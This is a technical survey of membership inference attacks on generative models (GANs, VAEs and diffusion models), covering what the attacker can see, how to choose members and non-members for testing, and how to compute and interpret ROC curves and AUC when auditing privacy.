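# Membership inference attacks on generative models trained without differential privacy: white-box and black-box methods and their AUC

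## Membership inference, generative models and what the attacker can see

A membership inference attack decides whether a given record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record, which could be a photograph of a face, a hospital patient's chart or a log of someone's movements around a city. A record in the training set is called a member, a record outside it is a non-member, and the model under attack is the target model (some papers write "victim model"). Membership can be sensitive. For example, if a training set holds only patients with one disease, knowing that a patient's record is a member reveals the diagnosis.

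Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace the idea to genetics, where Homer and colleagues showed that the published statistics of a genomic dataset can reveal whether a particular genome is in it. Shokri and colleagues later attacked neural-network classifiers, models that assign a label to each input. Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *LOGAN*, ran the first attacks on generative models, which produce new records that resemble the training data, such as faces of people who do not exist. Researchers still run attacks from two later papers. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, introduced the Monte Carlo and reconstruction attacks. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *GAN-Leaks*, built one attack that works at several levels of access and sorted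 the existing attacks by what the attacker can see.

### The test on one record

Chen and colleagues write the attack as a function:

$$\mathcal{A}\big(x, \mathcal{M}(\theta)\big) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $x$ is the record, $\theta$ is the target model's weights, and an output of 1 means "member". The publishing mechanism $\mathcal{M}$ maps the weights to what the attacker receives. For example, $\mathcal{M}(\theta)$ is $\theta$ itself if the developer uploads the weights, or a file of generated images if the developer releases only that file.

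An ideal attacker would compute the probability that $x$ is a member, given everything it can see, and answer yes when that probability exceeds 1/2. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a deep generative model, so real attacks compute a membership score $s(x)$ instead, with higher scores meaning that membership is more likely. They answer yes when $s(x) \geq \tau$ for some threshold $\tau$. Several papers use a distance or an error, where lower means more likely, in which case the score is its negative. The attacks differ mostly in how they compute $s(x)$.

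Most of these attacks judge one record at a time. Hilprecht and colleagues added set membership inference, in which the attacker sees two groups of records and decides which group came from the training set. They had in mind a regulator who suspects that a company trained on a dataset without permission. The group version is easier because the attacker can combine weak evidence from many records.

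### Why a generator is harder to attack than a classifier

A classifier takes a record as input and returns a confidence for each label. Training passes over the same finite set of records again and again, often tens to hundreds of times, as Hu and colleagues note, and the classifier usually ends up more confident on those records than on fresh ones. So the attacker can enter $x$ and read off the answer. One attack in their survey uses the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that is small when the classifier gives the true label $y$ a high confidence, and answers "member" when

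$$\mathcal{L}\big(\hat{p}(y \mid x),\, y\big) \leq \tau$$

where $\hat{p}(y \mid x)$ is the list of confidences. One query per record is enough.

A generator takes random numbers rather than $x$ as input, and nothing in the record it outputs refers to $x$. Hayes and colleagues expected generative models to be harder targets because this signal is missing. The natural replacement for a classifier's confidence would be the probability that the generator produces $x$, but Chen and colleagues point out that the output distribution has no explicit density function to evaluate. The attacker has to estimate this probability instead, for example by drawing many samples and measuring how close they come to $x$.

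Such estimates have a second problem, however much the developer discloses. Generative adversarial networks, the target of most early attacks, often fail to produce anything like some of their training records, a failure called mode dropping or mode collapse. The attacker then can't distinguish members in the neglected regions from non-members. When Chen and colleagues attacked four face generators using only generated samples, the attack did little better than guessing against the two that made the least realistic faces. They suspected that poor generation was the cause. If so, a failed attack could mean that the generator is poor rather than that it protects its training data.

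This difficulty depends on which parts of the model the attacker has access to, because some parts take a record as input.

### The parts of a model that an attack can use

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks. The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, a vector of random numbers, into a sample $G(z)$. In PyTorch's *Progressive Growing of GANs (PGAN)*, a public face generator, the latent code is 512 numbers long. The discriminator $D$ takes a record, real or generated, and outputs an estimate of the probability that it came from the training set. The two networks train against each other on one objective:

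$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Updates to the discriminator push $D(x)$ up on training records and $D(G(z))$ down on generated ones. Updates to the generator push $D(G(z))$ back up, so its samples become harder to tell from real data. Only the discriminator receives the training records directly; they affect the generator through the discriminator's gradients. Unlike the generator, the discriminator takes a record as input, so anyone who has the discriminator can enter $x$ and get back a number, much as with a classifier. Developers usually discard the discriminator after training, since making samples needs only $G$.

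A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps a record $x$ to the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over latent codes. The decoder takes a code $z$ drawn from that distribution and tries to rebuild $x$. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution, $p(x \mid z)$ is the decoder's, and $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, in practice often a distance between $x$ and its rebuilt copy. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's distribution strays from the standard Gaussian. To make new samples, a user draws $z$ from that Gaussian and runs the decoder alone, so the decoder does the job of a GAN's generator. An attacker with both halves can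 send $x$ through and see how well it comes back, and training has directly rewarded good copies of the members.

Diffusion models are the newest of the three types. Guo, Han and Wu (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, set out the standard version, in which training takes a record $x_0$, picks a timestep $t$ and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \epsilon$$

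The factor $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so almost nothing of the record remains at the last timestep. The network takes $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise, and its loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. Generation reverses the process, starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. An attacker who has the weights can add known noise to $x$, run the network and check the prediction. Each timestep has its own error, and Guo and colleagues warn that a model can overfit a record badly at some timesteps while the record looks ordinary on average.

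### Overfitting, and what ordinary training leaves out

All these attacks rely on the model behaving differently on members and non-members. The difference usually comes from overfitting, which Hayes and colleagues define as a failure to generalise well outside the training data. Overfitting in a classifier is easy to measure by comparing its accuracy on training records with its accuracy on new ones. A generator has no accuracy to compare, and Hilprecht and colleagues concede that overfitting here is "neither straightforward to define nor identify". They treat it as memorisation, so an overfitted generator produces copies or near copies of its training records.

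Both papers also propose using the attack's success to measure overfitting. This is sensible, but it makes "the attack worked because the model overfitted" nearly circular unless another measure confirms the overfitting. A model can also leak membership without overfitting on average, because a single unusual record can still affect it. Hu and colleagues report that Long and colleagues correctly identified particular vulnerable records in classifiers whose training and test accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

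Differential privacy (DP) limits the size of that mark. A randomised training procedure $T$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[T(D) \in S] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[T(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The outcome is the trained model, and the same bound covers anything computed from the model without using the training data again, including its samples. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the permitted factor is about 148, which is a very weak guarantee on its own.

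The standard way to get such a guarantee for a neural network is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of records, computes a gradient for each (the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the loss on that record), averages them and takes a step. DP-SGD replaces the average with

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max\big(1, \|g_i\|/C\big)} + \mathcal{N}\big(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I\big)\right]$$

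where $B$ is the batch size and $g_i$ is the gradient of record $i$. The division clips each gradient: any gradient longer than the bound $C$ shrinks to length $C$. The second term adds Gaussian noise whose size scales with $C$. Clipping caps how far one record can move the weights in a step, and the noise then masks a movement of that size. Noise without clipping would not be enough, since a record with a huge gradient could still stand out.

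Ordinary training neither clips each record's gradient nor adds noise. An unusual record can therefore change the weights as much as its gradient dictates on every pass through the data, and no $\varepsilon$ bounds its effect on the trained model. Not every model trained this way leaks its members, but nothing rules out leakage in advance, so it has to be tested with attacks. Developers have a reason to skip DP-SGD, since Guo and colleagues say that its noise substantially degrades the quality of what a model generates and increases the computation required, especially for diffusion models.

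### Five levels of access

Chen and colleagues sort attacks on GANs into four levels, according to whether the attacker can access the discriminator, the generator and the latent code. Covering attackers who also have their own real data requires a fifth level.

An attacker with both the discriminator and the generator has the most information. Chen and colleagues consider this rare, since it requires a developer to publish the whole GAN, and *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks* (2023) calls attacks on the discriminator unsatisfying in practice because developers would typically release only the generator. This objection holds for commercial services but less well for research code, which sometimes includes both networks. The official code release for *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, an influential face generator,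 includes the discriminator and two versions of the generator. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers both networks for a set of GANs trained on the ImageNet photo collection.

More often the developer publishes the generator's weights but not the discriminator's. For example, Hugging Face's *pytorch pretrained BigGAN*, a repackaging of DeepMind's image generator BigGAN, includes only the generator because DeepMind did not release the discriminator's weights. With the generator's weights, the attacker can compute gradients to find which small change to $z$ would bring $G(z)$ closer to $x$.

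A developer can also keep the model on its own servers and let users choose the latent code. The attacker can then try one code after another and look at the results, but has no gradients to guide the search. Chen and colleagues have in mind image-processing and face-editing tools, where a user changes a feature of a picture by moving its latent code, but they don't name a specific product. The PyTorch face generator also accepts chosen codes, but its weights are public, so an attacker would have no reason to rely on the codes alone.

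When an institution publishes synthetic records in place of private ones, the attacker usually sees only those samples and cannot query the generator. *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation* tests this case on synthetic gene-activity profiles. The attacker receives the released synthetic dataset and a list of candidate records.

Some attacks on released samples also need reference data, which are real records from a similar source. These help correct for records that any generator would come close to, whether or not it had trained on them. The gene-activity benchmark includes such attacks for only one of its datasets because its breast-cancer dataset was too small to spare any reference records. A real attacker may face the same shortage, particularly with rare diseases. *Generated Distributions Are All You Need for Membership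 Inference Attacks* (Zhang, 2024) treats the generator as a black box but, despite its title, also relies on a set of known non-members.

| What the attacker has | Name in GAN-Leaks | A real release | Main attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator and generator | Accessible discriminator (full model) | Official files for *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* | White-box attack of Hayes and colleagues |
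| Generator weights | White-box | BigGAN, as packaged by Hugging Face | White-box GAN-Leaks; for VAEs, the reconstruction attack, which needs the encoder too |
| Chosen latent codes | Partial black-box | Face-editing tools with private weights (a kind of product, no named release) | Partial black-box GAN-Leaks |
| Samples alone | Full black-box | Synthetic gene-activity data | Monte Carlo; full black-box GAN-Leaks; basic black-box attack of Hayes and colleagues |
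| Samples plus reference data | No separate name | Synthetic gene-activity data, with real profiles held out as a reference | Calibrated GAN-Leaks; DOMIAS, which compares densities; the attack of Zhang |

Papers define the attacker's access differently, so two "white-box" results may describe attackers with quite different resources. Hayes and colleagues' white-box attacker has the model's parameters and, against a GAN, uses the discriminator. Chen and colleagues' white-box attacker has the generator but not the discriminator. Hu and colleagues give the white-box attacker everything, including knowledge of the training data's distribution, which their black-box attacker also has. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) adds a "partial white-box" setting, with some access to the model and some information about its training data. Work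 on diffusion models also has a gray-box setting, where the attacker sees the intermediate outputs of the denoising steps but not the weights.

Assumptions outside the model matter too. Hayes and colleagues let even their black-box attacker know how many records the training set contains.

### Where the 2019 and 2020 attacks belong

The Monte Carlo attack of 2019 is a black-box attack. It counts the generated samples that fall near the record, without using weights, gradients, the discriminator or latent codes. Hilprecht and colleagues, who introduced it, state that it requires only a sufficiently large number of samples. An attacker with the weights can also run it, but would use them only to generate unlimited samples. Hu and colleagues also class the attack as black-box, although they describe it as designed for GANs. Hilprecht and colleagues present it as suitable for any model that yields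 samples, and in their tests it worked better on VAEs.

The attack requires a measure of distance between images. In the 2019 tests on handwritten digits, the most successful measure compared images along 40 principal components, the directions in which a collection of images varies most. Hilprecht and colleagues computed those components from real digits that they had set aside from both the members and the non-members, so that version of the attack used a little outside data. An attacker without any could presumably compute the components from the generated samples instead.

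The same paper's white-box attack, the reconstruction attack, works only on VAEs and scores a record by how accurately the model rebuilds it. Hu and colleagues label it white-box because it has to run both the encoder and the decoder on the attacker's record. It doesn't need gradients, so an online service that exposed both halves would be enough, while a developer who released only the decoder would block the attack in its published form. The 2019 paper also uses "white-box attack" for the discriminator attack of Hayes and colleagues, a baseline in its experiments. Because the paper's title also names its two new attacks together, a reader can easily apply the term to the wrong one.

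GAN-Leaks is a family of attacks that need different levels of access to the generator. Each version looks for the generator output closest to $x$ and uses the distance between them to judge membership. The full black-box version takes the nearest of the samples it has, the partial black-box version searches over latent codes by trial and error, and the white-box version searches with gradients. Calibration, which is optional at all three levels, subtracts the distance between $x$ and the closest output found for a reference model. To calibrate black-box attacks on generators trained on one collection of celebrity faces, Chen and colleagues trained a reference GAN on a different face collection. When calibrated this way, the full black-box attack needs reference data as well as samples.

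LOGAN's white-box attack uses the target's own discriminator. Its basic black-box attack trains a substitute GAN on samples generated by the target and uses that GAN's discriminator instead. A stronger black-box variant also uses outside knowledge of training or test records. The gene-activity benchmark lists its LOGAN attack among those that require reference data, whereas Chen and colleagues list the basic black-box version among those that use only generated samples.

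## Choosing the members and non-members to test

To measure how well an attack works, researchers need records whose membership they know. The usual way to get them is to play both developer and attacker:

1. Take one dataset and remove duplicate records.
2. Shuffle it and split it in two before any training.
3. Train the target model on one part and hold out the other.
4. Draw the same number of records at random from each part.
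5. Compute every drawn record's membership score and compare the two groups.

Studies usually summarize the comparison with an AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation).

A duplicated record can land on both sides of the split, in which case the model has trained on a supposed non-member. Chen and colleagues removed hospital patients with identical feature vectors, which left 41,307 of 46,520 patients. Keeping duplicates would tend to lower the AUC, whereas most of the mistakes in the rest of this section raise it.

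Testing equal numbers of members and non-members makes accuracy easy to interpret, since guessing then scores 50%. With ten non-members per member, an attack that always answers "non-member" would be right 91% of the time. The AUC doesn't depend on the ratio. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), going from equal numbers to one member per ten non-members changed the attack's AUC on a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion only from 0.662 to 0.661. Hilprecht and colleagues concede that their attacker may have an advantage because it knows that exactly half the records are members and labels the top-scoring half accordingly.

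### Non-members from another source

When a dataset is split at random into members and non-members, the two groups differ systematically only in whether the model trained on them. But developers of large image models seldom set aside a matching sample, so researchers studying those models often collect non-members later from other sources. If the new images differ in subject, date or caption style, the attack may detect that difference, which raises the AUC even if the model leaks nothing.

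Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark called CopyMark to measure the problem. It has five setups. Two reproduce flawed designs from earlier papers:

- **Faces.** The target is a diffusion model trained on 50,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA for 500 epochs (passes over the data). The non-members come from FFHQ, a different face collection.
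- **LAION against MS-COCO.** The target is Stable Diffusion v1.5, trained for one epoch on about 600 million web images from the LAION collection. The non-members come from MS-COCO, a separate photo dataset.

The other three are meant as corrections, and all use models trained for a single epoch:

- **LAION against LAION.** The target is again Stable Diffusion v1.5, but the non-members come from a multilingual part of LAION with captions translated into English.
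- **CommonCanvas.** The model trained on about 2.5 million Creative Commons images. The non-members come from MS-COCO, so some difference in source remains.
- **Kohaku.** The model trained on 5.2 million comic images from the HakuBooru collection, and the non-members come from the rest of that collection.

Liang and You ran several published attacks on each setup. SecMI, PIA and PFAMI all score a record by some form of the model's denoising error. GSA trains a classifier on the model's gradients, and the table gives results for the first of its two variants. For comparison, Liang and You also trained a "blind" classifier on the images alone, without access to the diffusion model. The last two columns give the shares of members and non-members flagged, respectively, among records that neither classifier had trained on.

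| Setup | SecMI AUC | PIA AUC | PFAMI AUC | GSA, fresh records | Blind classifier, fresh records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (flawed) | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.917 | 95% / 1% | 99% / 1% |
| LAION against MS-COCO (flawed) | 0.699 | 0.762 | 0.587 | 86% / 10% | 90% / 12% |
| LAION against LAION | 0.523 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 70% / 27% | 46% / 39% |
| CommonCanvas | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.503 | 89% / 31% | 88% / 16% |
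| Kohaku | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.498 | 57% / 42% | 42% / 31% |

The two LAION setups give the cleanest comparison because they use the same model and source of members, and differ only in their non-members. PIA's AUC drops from 0.762 to 0.535, so most of its apparent success came from using MS-COCO as non-members. The faces setup is harder to interpret because PFAMI's AUC of 0.917 could come from the 500 epochs, the second face collection or both.

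GSA has an AUC of 1.000 in all five setups, but only on the records its classifier trained on. The blind classifier's AUCs, also on its own training records, are 1.000 for both flawed setups and 0.685, 1.000 and 1.000 for the other three. The 0.685 must be an error, because Liang and You also report that the classifier identified 99.7% of the members in that setup at a 1% false-positive rate, which requires an AUC above 0.98.

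The corrected setups also have some shift between members and non-members. In CommonCanvas, Liang and You's blind classifier caught 88% of the members while wrongly flagging 16% of the non-members, although they call the shift minor because a simple boundary drawn through compressed image features barely separated the two groups. In Kohaku, they took members from the range of image IDs used in training and non-members from outside it. If the IDs follow upload order, as they do on many image boards, this splits the images by date, which might explain why the blind classifier did somewhat better than chance there. The three denoising-error attacks still scored near 0.5, even though a shift could have raised their scores.

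### Tests that never consult the target model

A blind test like this one is the most direct check for a difference in source. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) applied such tests to eight published test sets for large text and image models. On all eight, a simple method that did not use the model beat the best published attack. One set took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. A classifier based only on which words appeared identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack.

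Another of the eight, LAION-MI, is the source of the non-members in CopyMark's LAION-against-LAION setup. Its makers tried to match the two groups by filtering the non-member images on aesthetic score, translating the captions and keeping a subset that was hard to tell from the members on average. Das and colleagues looked only at the captions. They found a non-breaking space, an invisible formatting character, in 0.3% of member captions and in no non-member captions, because the translation software cannot produce one. Searching for other telltale strings identified 8.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best published attack.

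This makes it harder to interpret GSA's result on that setup, the only one where GSA clearly beat the blind classifier. GSA may have detected membership, or it may have detected the translated text in the captions, which Stable Diffusion also takes as input and which could therefore affect its gradients. A classifier given only images could not detect the translation.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes another kind of blind test, in which the auditor runs the same attack on a model trained on none of the suspect records, keeping their labels unchanged. Any success on this model must come from the data, so only accuracy above that level counts as evidence of membership. The test measures the particular shift that the attack can exploit, but it requires a second, comparable model.

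Passing a blind test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the test can miss differences between members and non-members. Qi and colleagues built a test set called FlickrMIA-25 for newer image generators, with members from LAION and non-members from Flickr photographs released after 1 January 2025, so the two groups differ in both source and date. They call the set unbiased because a linear classifier on image features reached only 51.8% accuracy. Yet SecMI had an AUC of 0.347 when they ran it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with this set. An attack that can't separate the groups should have an AUC near 0.5, so a value this low means that SecMI's score does separate them, but in the wrong direction. The most likely reason is that the Flickr photographs are easier to denoise. The AUC of 0.669 that their own attack reached on the same set may therefore also partly reflect the shift between the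 groups.

Das and colleagues recommend attacking models whose developers made a random split, instead of using reconstructed test sets. They suggest DataComp, which draws its training pools at random from 12.8 billion image–text pairs. If the developer filtered a pool before training, the researcher has to apply the same filter to the non-members. The image models that come with DataComp are not generators, so anyone studying image generation would first have to train a generator on a pool.

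### Overtrained models and small subsets

A clean split can still give a misleading AUC if the model is trained in an unusual way. Hilprecht and colleagues trained on random 10% subsets of standard image collections "to provoke overfitting" and drew their non-members from the other 90%. For handwritten digits, they used 6,000 training images and trained the variational autoencoder for 300 epochs and the GAN for 500. When they trained the autoencoder on 40% of the digits, the Monte Carlo attack's accuracy on single records fell from 60% to 51%.

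Early tests on diffusion models had the same weakness. According to Liang and You, researchers testing attacks trained their models on 8,000 or 25,000 small photographs for between 400 and 4,096 epochs. Developers also train small diffusion models for many epochs because it improves the output, but the large models in copyright lawsuits were trained for one or two epochs.

Researchers now often test attacks on a large model fine-tuned on a small dataset. For example, *Noise as a Probe* (2026) describes fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on 416 Pokémon images, with 417 others as non-members. Qi and colleagues object that such tests exaggerate memorisation and so overstate how well the attacks would find the original training data. The objection is fair for claims about the original training data, but these tests are right for people who fine-tune image models on a few hundred pictures. Likewise,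 a hospital that trains a generator on data from 500 patients needs a test on a model trained on about that many.

### Splitting by image or by person

Some datasets hold several records per person, so "random split" could mean two things. The researcher can shuffle photographs, in which case one person's pictures may fall on both sides, or shuffle people and keep all of each person's pictures together. Chen and colleagues compared the two on 20,000 CelebA faces. Their white-box attack had the following AUCs:

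| Target model | Random photographs | Whole people |
|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| DCGAN | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| VAEGAN | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Splitting by person makes the attack easier because the model has not trained on any pictures of the non-members. If the photographs are shuffled instead, the model may have trained on other pictures of the person in a held-out picture, and it can then produce something close to that picture too. When the attack used only generated samples, the AUC differed by at most 0.02 between the two splits, but the attack barely worked under either.

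Splitting by photograph tests whether the attacker can tell that a particular picture was in the training set, while splitting by person tests whether the attacker can tell that any of someone's pictures were used. The second is usually what a patient or a user worries about, and Chen and colleagues also consider that breach more likely. Either split is valid, but a person-level AUC does not measure how well an attacker identifies single images and is not comparable with another paper's image-level result. In GAN-Leaks, the uncalibrated AUCs in the calibration experiment match the person-level figures exactly, so the calibrated white-box AUC of 0.68 on PGGAN appears to come from the person-level split, which is easier for the attacker.

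Photographs of the same person resemble each other, so 1,000 photographs of 50 people carry less information than 1,000 photographs of 1,000 people. An error bar computed as if every photograph were independent will be too narrow.

### Choosing thresholds on separate data

Unlike an AUC, an accuracy or a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold. If the researcher picks the best threshold on the test records themselves, even a useless score looks informative, especially in a small test. With a threshold chosen this way, a score that is pure noise gives an average accuracy of about 54% on 100 members and 100 non-members, and about 51% on 2,500 of each.

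In CopyMark, Liang and You drew two separate groups of records, set each threshold on one group, and applied it unchanged to the other. Simple thresholds carried over well. In the LAION-against-MS-COCO setup, PIA's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate gave 1.1% on the second group. The trained classifiers did much worse. GSA made no errors on the records it was trained on, but on new Kohaku images it wrongly flagged 42% of the non-members as members.

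The same rule applies to anything else the attack fits to data, such as the principal components used in the Monte Carlo attack's image distance. Otherwise, those components could depend on which digits were members. Some recent papers state their rule explicitly. For example, *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) compares diffusion attacks using a threshold "without training on the test set".

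### Many records on one model, or one record on many models

The designs described so far score many records against one trained model. Their AUC estimates how well the attack ranks a typical member above a typical non-member for that model, but it is a poor measure of any particular person's exposure. An AUC of 0.52 could mean that every member is very slightly exposed, or that a few are fully exposed and the rest are safe.

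The alternative is to pick one record and train many models, half with it and half without. The attack scores the record on every model. The AUC then measures how well those scores separate the models trained with the record from the models trained without it, which estimates the risk to that one record. There can't be a distribution shift between members and non-members, because the same record serves as both.

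Researchers must also choose what else varies between models, and they usually draw a new training set for each one. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports such an experiment on classifiers. The researchers trained models on different random datasets that all included the same vulnerable record. They then grouped the models by whether the attack identified the record as a member, to see how the rest of the training data affected the result.

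Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, argue that redrawing the dataset answers the wrong question for a developer about to release a model. A record may be an outlier in one dataset and ordinary in another, and the developer has only one dataset. They propose keeping it fixed:

1. Train a model on the real training set with a fresh random seed.
2. Replace the target record with a random outside record and train another model with a new seed.
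3. Run the attack on both models and note its answers.
4. Repeat, then compute the AUC over all the models.

They compared the two versions on Synthpop and Baynet, two generators of tabular data, using training sets of 1,000 records from two census-type datasets. They called a record high-risk if the attack's AUC on it exceeded 0.8. The redrawn version missed 94% of the records that were high-risk with the dataset fixed for Synthpop on both datasets, and 73% and 67% for Baynet. Their analysis suggests that the redrawn AUC is roughly the average of the fixed-dataset AUCs over many possible datasets, which would explain why the extreme values disappear.

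The miss rates make the errors sound larger than they are, because a record that scores 0.81 in one version and 0.79 in the other counts as a miss. The typical error for Synthpop was 0.07 on one dataset and 0.14 on the other. Neither generator is a deep neural network, and Guépin and colleagues suspect that small datasets make the gap larger. Their image classifier, trained on 10,000 pictures, had a miss rate of 40%.

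Whether the dataset is fixed or redrawn matters more when the attacker is well informed. Guépin and colleagues let one attacker know the whole training set except whether it included the target record. This knowledge raised the mean AUC from 0.601 to 0.792 with a fixed dataset, but only from 0.600 to 0.636 with redrawn datasets. An auditor who redrew the datasets would therefore have missed most of the increase in risk.

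Hilprecht and colleagues trained four autoencoders on different 10% subsets and found no significant difference in the Monte Carlo attack's average accuracy (p ≈ 0.64). This gives some support for using one model to measure an attack, but a given digit may not have been equally exposed in all four, because average accuracy can stay steady while individual risks change.

The choice between testing a single model and retraining with and without particular records usually depends on the compute available. Guépin and colleagues used 1,000 models per record for their generators, which is feasible for small tables but not for Stable Diffusion. A practical compromise for a medium-sized GAN is to run the one-model test first, then retrain with and without a few records that look unusual.

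### Checklist

- Write down the claim first: this photograph or this person, this model or this type of model.
- Remove duplicates, then split at random before training, by person if the claim is about people.
- Apply every filter, crop and caption tool to both halves.
- Match the number of training records and epochs to the model the claim is about.
- Draw equal numbers from each half, and report how many.
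- Fit thresholds, classifiers and distance measures on records that stay out of the final test.
- Run a blind test on everything the model receives, including captions, and report it next to the attack.
- Investigate any AUC well below 0.5 before trusting the others from the same test set.
- Repeat with several splits, and retrain with and without individual records if the claim is about their risk.

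## Scoring an attack with the ROC curve and AUC

Two rates describe an attack's yes-or-no answers at a given threshold $\tau$. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags as members. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. For $m$ members $x_i$ and $n$ non-members $y_j$,

$$\mathrm{TPR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[s(x_i) \geq \tau], \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s(y_j) \geq \tau]$$

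Lowering the threshold flags more members and non-members, so both rates rise from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls. Random guessing flags equal fractions of members and non-members, which gives a diagonal line. A perfect attack flags every member before it flags any non-member, so its curve goes straight up the left side and then across the top. The AUC is the area under the curve.

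### An example with eight records

Suppose an attacker has a batch of generated samples and measures how far each of eight records is from its nearest sample. The four members are at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and the four non-members at 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. A short distance counts as evidence of membership, so the score is the negative of the distance. Raising the cut-off one record at a time gives these rates:

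| Flag distances up to | Record added | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | member | 25% | 0% |
| 0.3 | non-member | 25% | 25% |
| 0.4 | member | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | member | 75% | 25% |
| 0.6 | non-member | 75% | 50% |
| 0.8 | non-member | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | member | 100% | 75% |
| 1.0 | non-member | 100% | 100% |

The curve rises by 0.25 at each member and moves right by 0.25 at each non-member. The area under it consists of four columns, each 0.25 wide, with heights of 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. Their total area is the AUC, which is 0.6875, or about 0.69.

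Each column belongs to one non-member, and its height is the share of members that outscore that non-member. Averaging the heights gives the share of all member–non-member pairs in which the member has the higher score. Counting the pairs directly gives the same answer: the member at 0.2 beats all four non-members, the members at 0.4 and 0.5 beat three each, and the member at 0.9 beats one. That makes 11 of 16 pairs. In general,

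$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s(x_i) > s(y_j)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s(x_i) = s(y_j)]\Big)$$

which is the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member, with ties counted half. If the non-member at 0.6 had been at 0.5 instead, it would have tied with a member, and the AUC would have been 10.5/16, or 0.66. Ties are common in attacks that count something. The Monte Carlo attack, for example, gives a score of zero to every record with no generated sample nearby. A script that sorts the scores and leaves tied records in file order will inflate the AUC if the file lists the members first.

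The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring the distances or taking their logarithms leaves it unchanged. The AUCs of two attacks on the same records are therefore comparable even if their scores have different units.

A paper could correctly report an AUC of 69%, an accuracy of 75% or a TPR of 25% at zero FPR for this attack on the same eight records. The four closest records are three members and one non-member, so labeling those four as members gives an accuracy of 75%. The TPR at zero FPR is 25% because only one of the four members is closer than the closest non-member.

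### How much an AUC varies by luck

If a score carries no information, every ordering of the members and non-members is equally likely. The AUC then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

For the eight records, the standard error of the AUC at chance level is 0.22, so an AUC of 0.69 is less than one standard error above chance. A score unrelated to membership would give an AUC at least that high in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 24% of the time. The standard error falls to 0.041 with 100 members and 100 non-members, and to 0.004 with 10,000 of each. An AUC of 0.55 is therefore unremarkable with 100 of each, but about twelve standard errors above chance with 10,000 of each.

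Trying many versions of an attack makes it more likely that the best AUC is high by chance. With 100 members and 100 non-members, the best of 20 independent scores that carry no information about membership would have an AUC of about 0.58 on average.

The formula applies only at chance, and it assumes independent records and no ties. When the AUC is not at chance, researchers usually use the bootstrap. They draw records from the test set with replacement, recompute the AUC, repeat this many times and take the standard deviation of the results. If the test set has several photographs per person, they should resample people rather than photographs. *CheckMIABench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on language models, gives standard errors from 1,000 bootstrap samples. On its cleaned test set for the Pythia models, none of the attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 at any model size.

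Bootstrapping the difference between two attacks' AUCs is a better way to compare them on the same records, since an easy draw of records usually helps both. None of these error estimates includes the variation from retraining the target model with a different random seed, and measuring that variation requires training more models.

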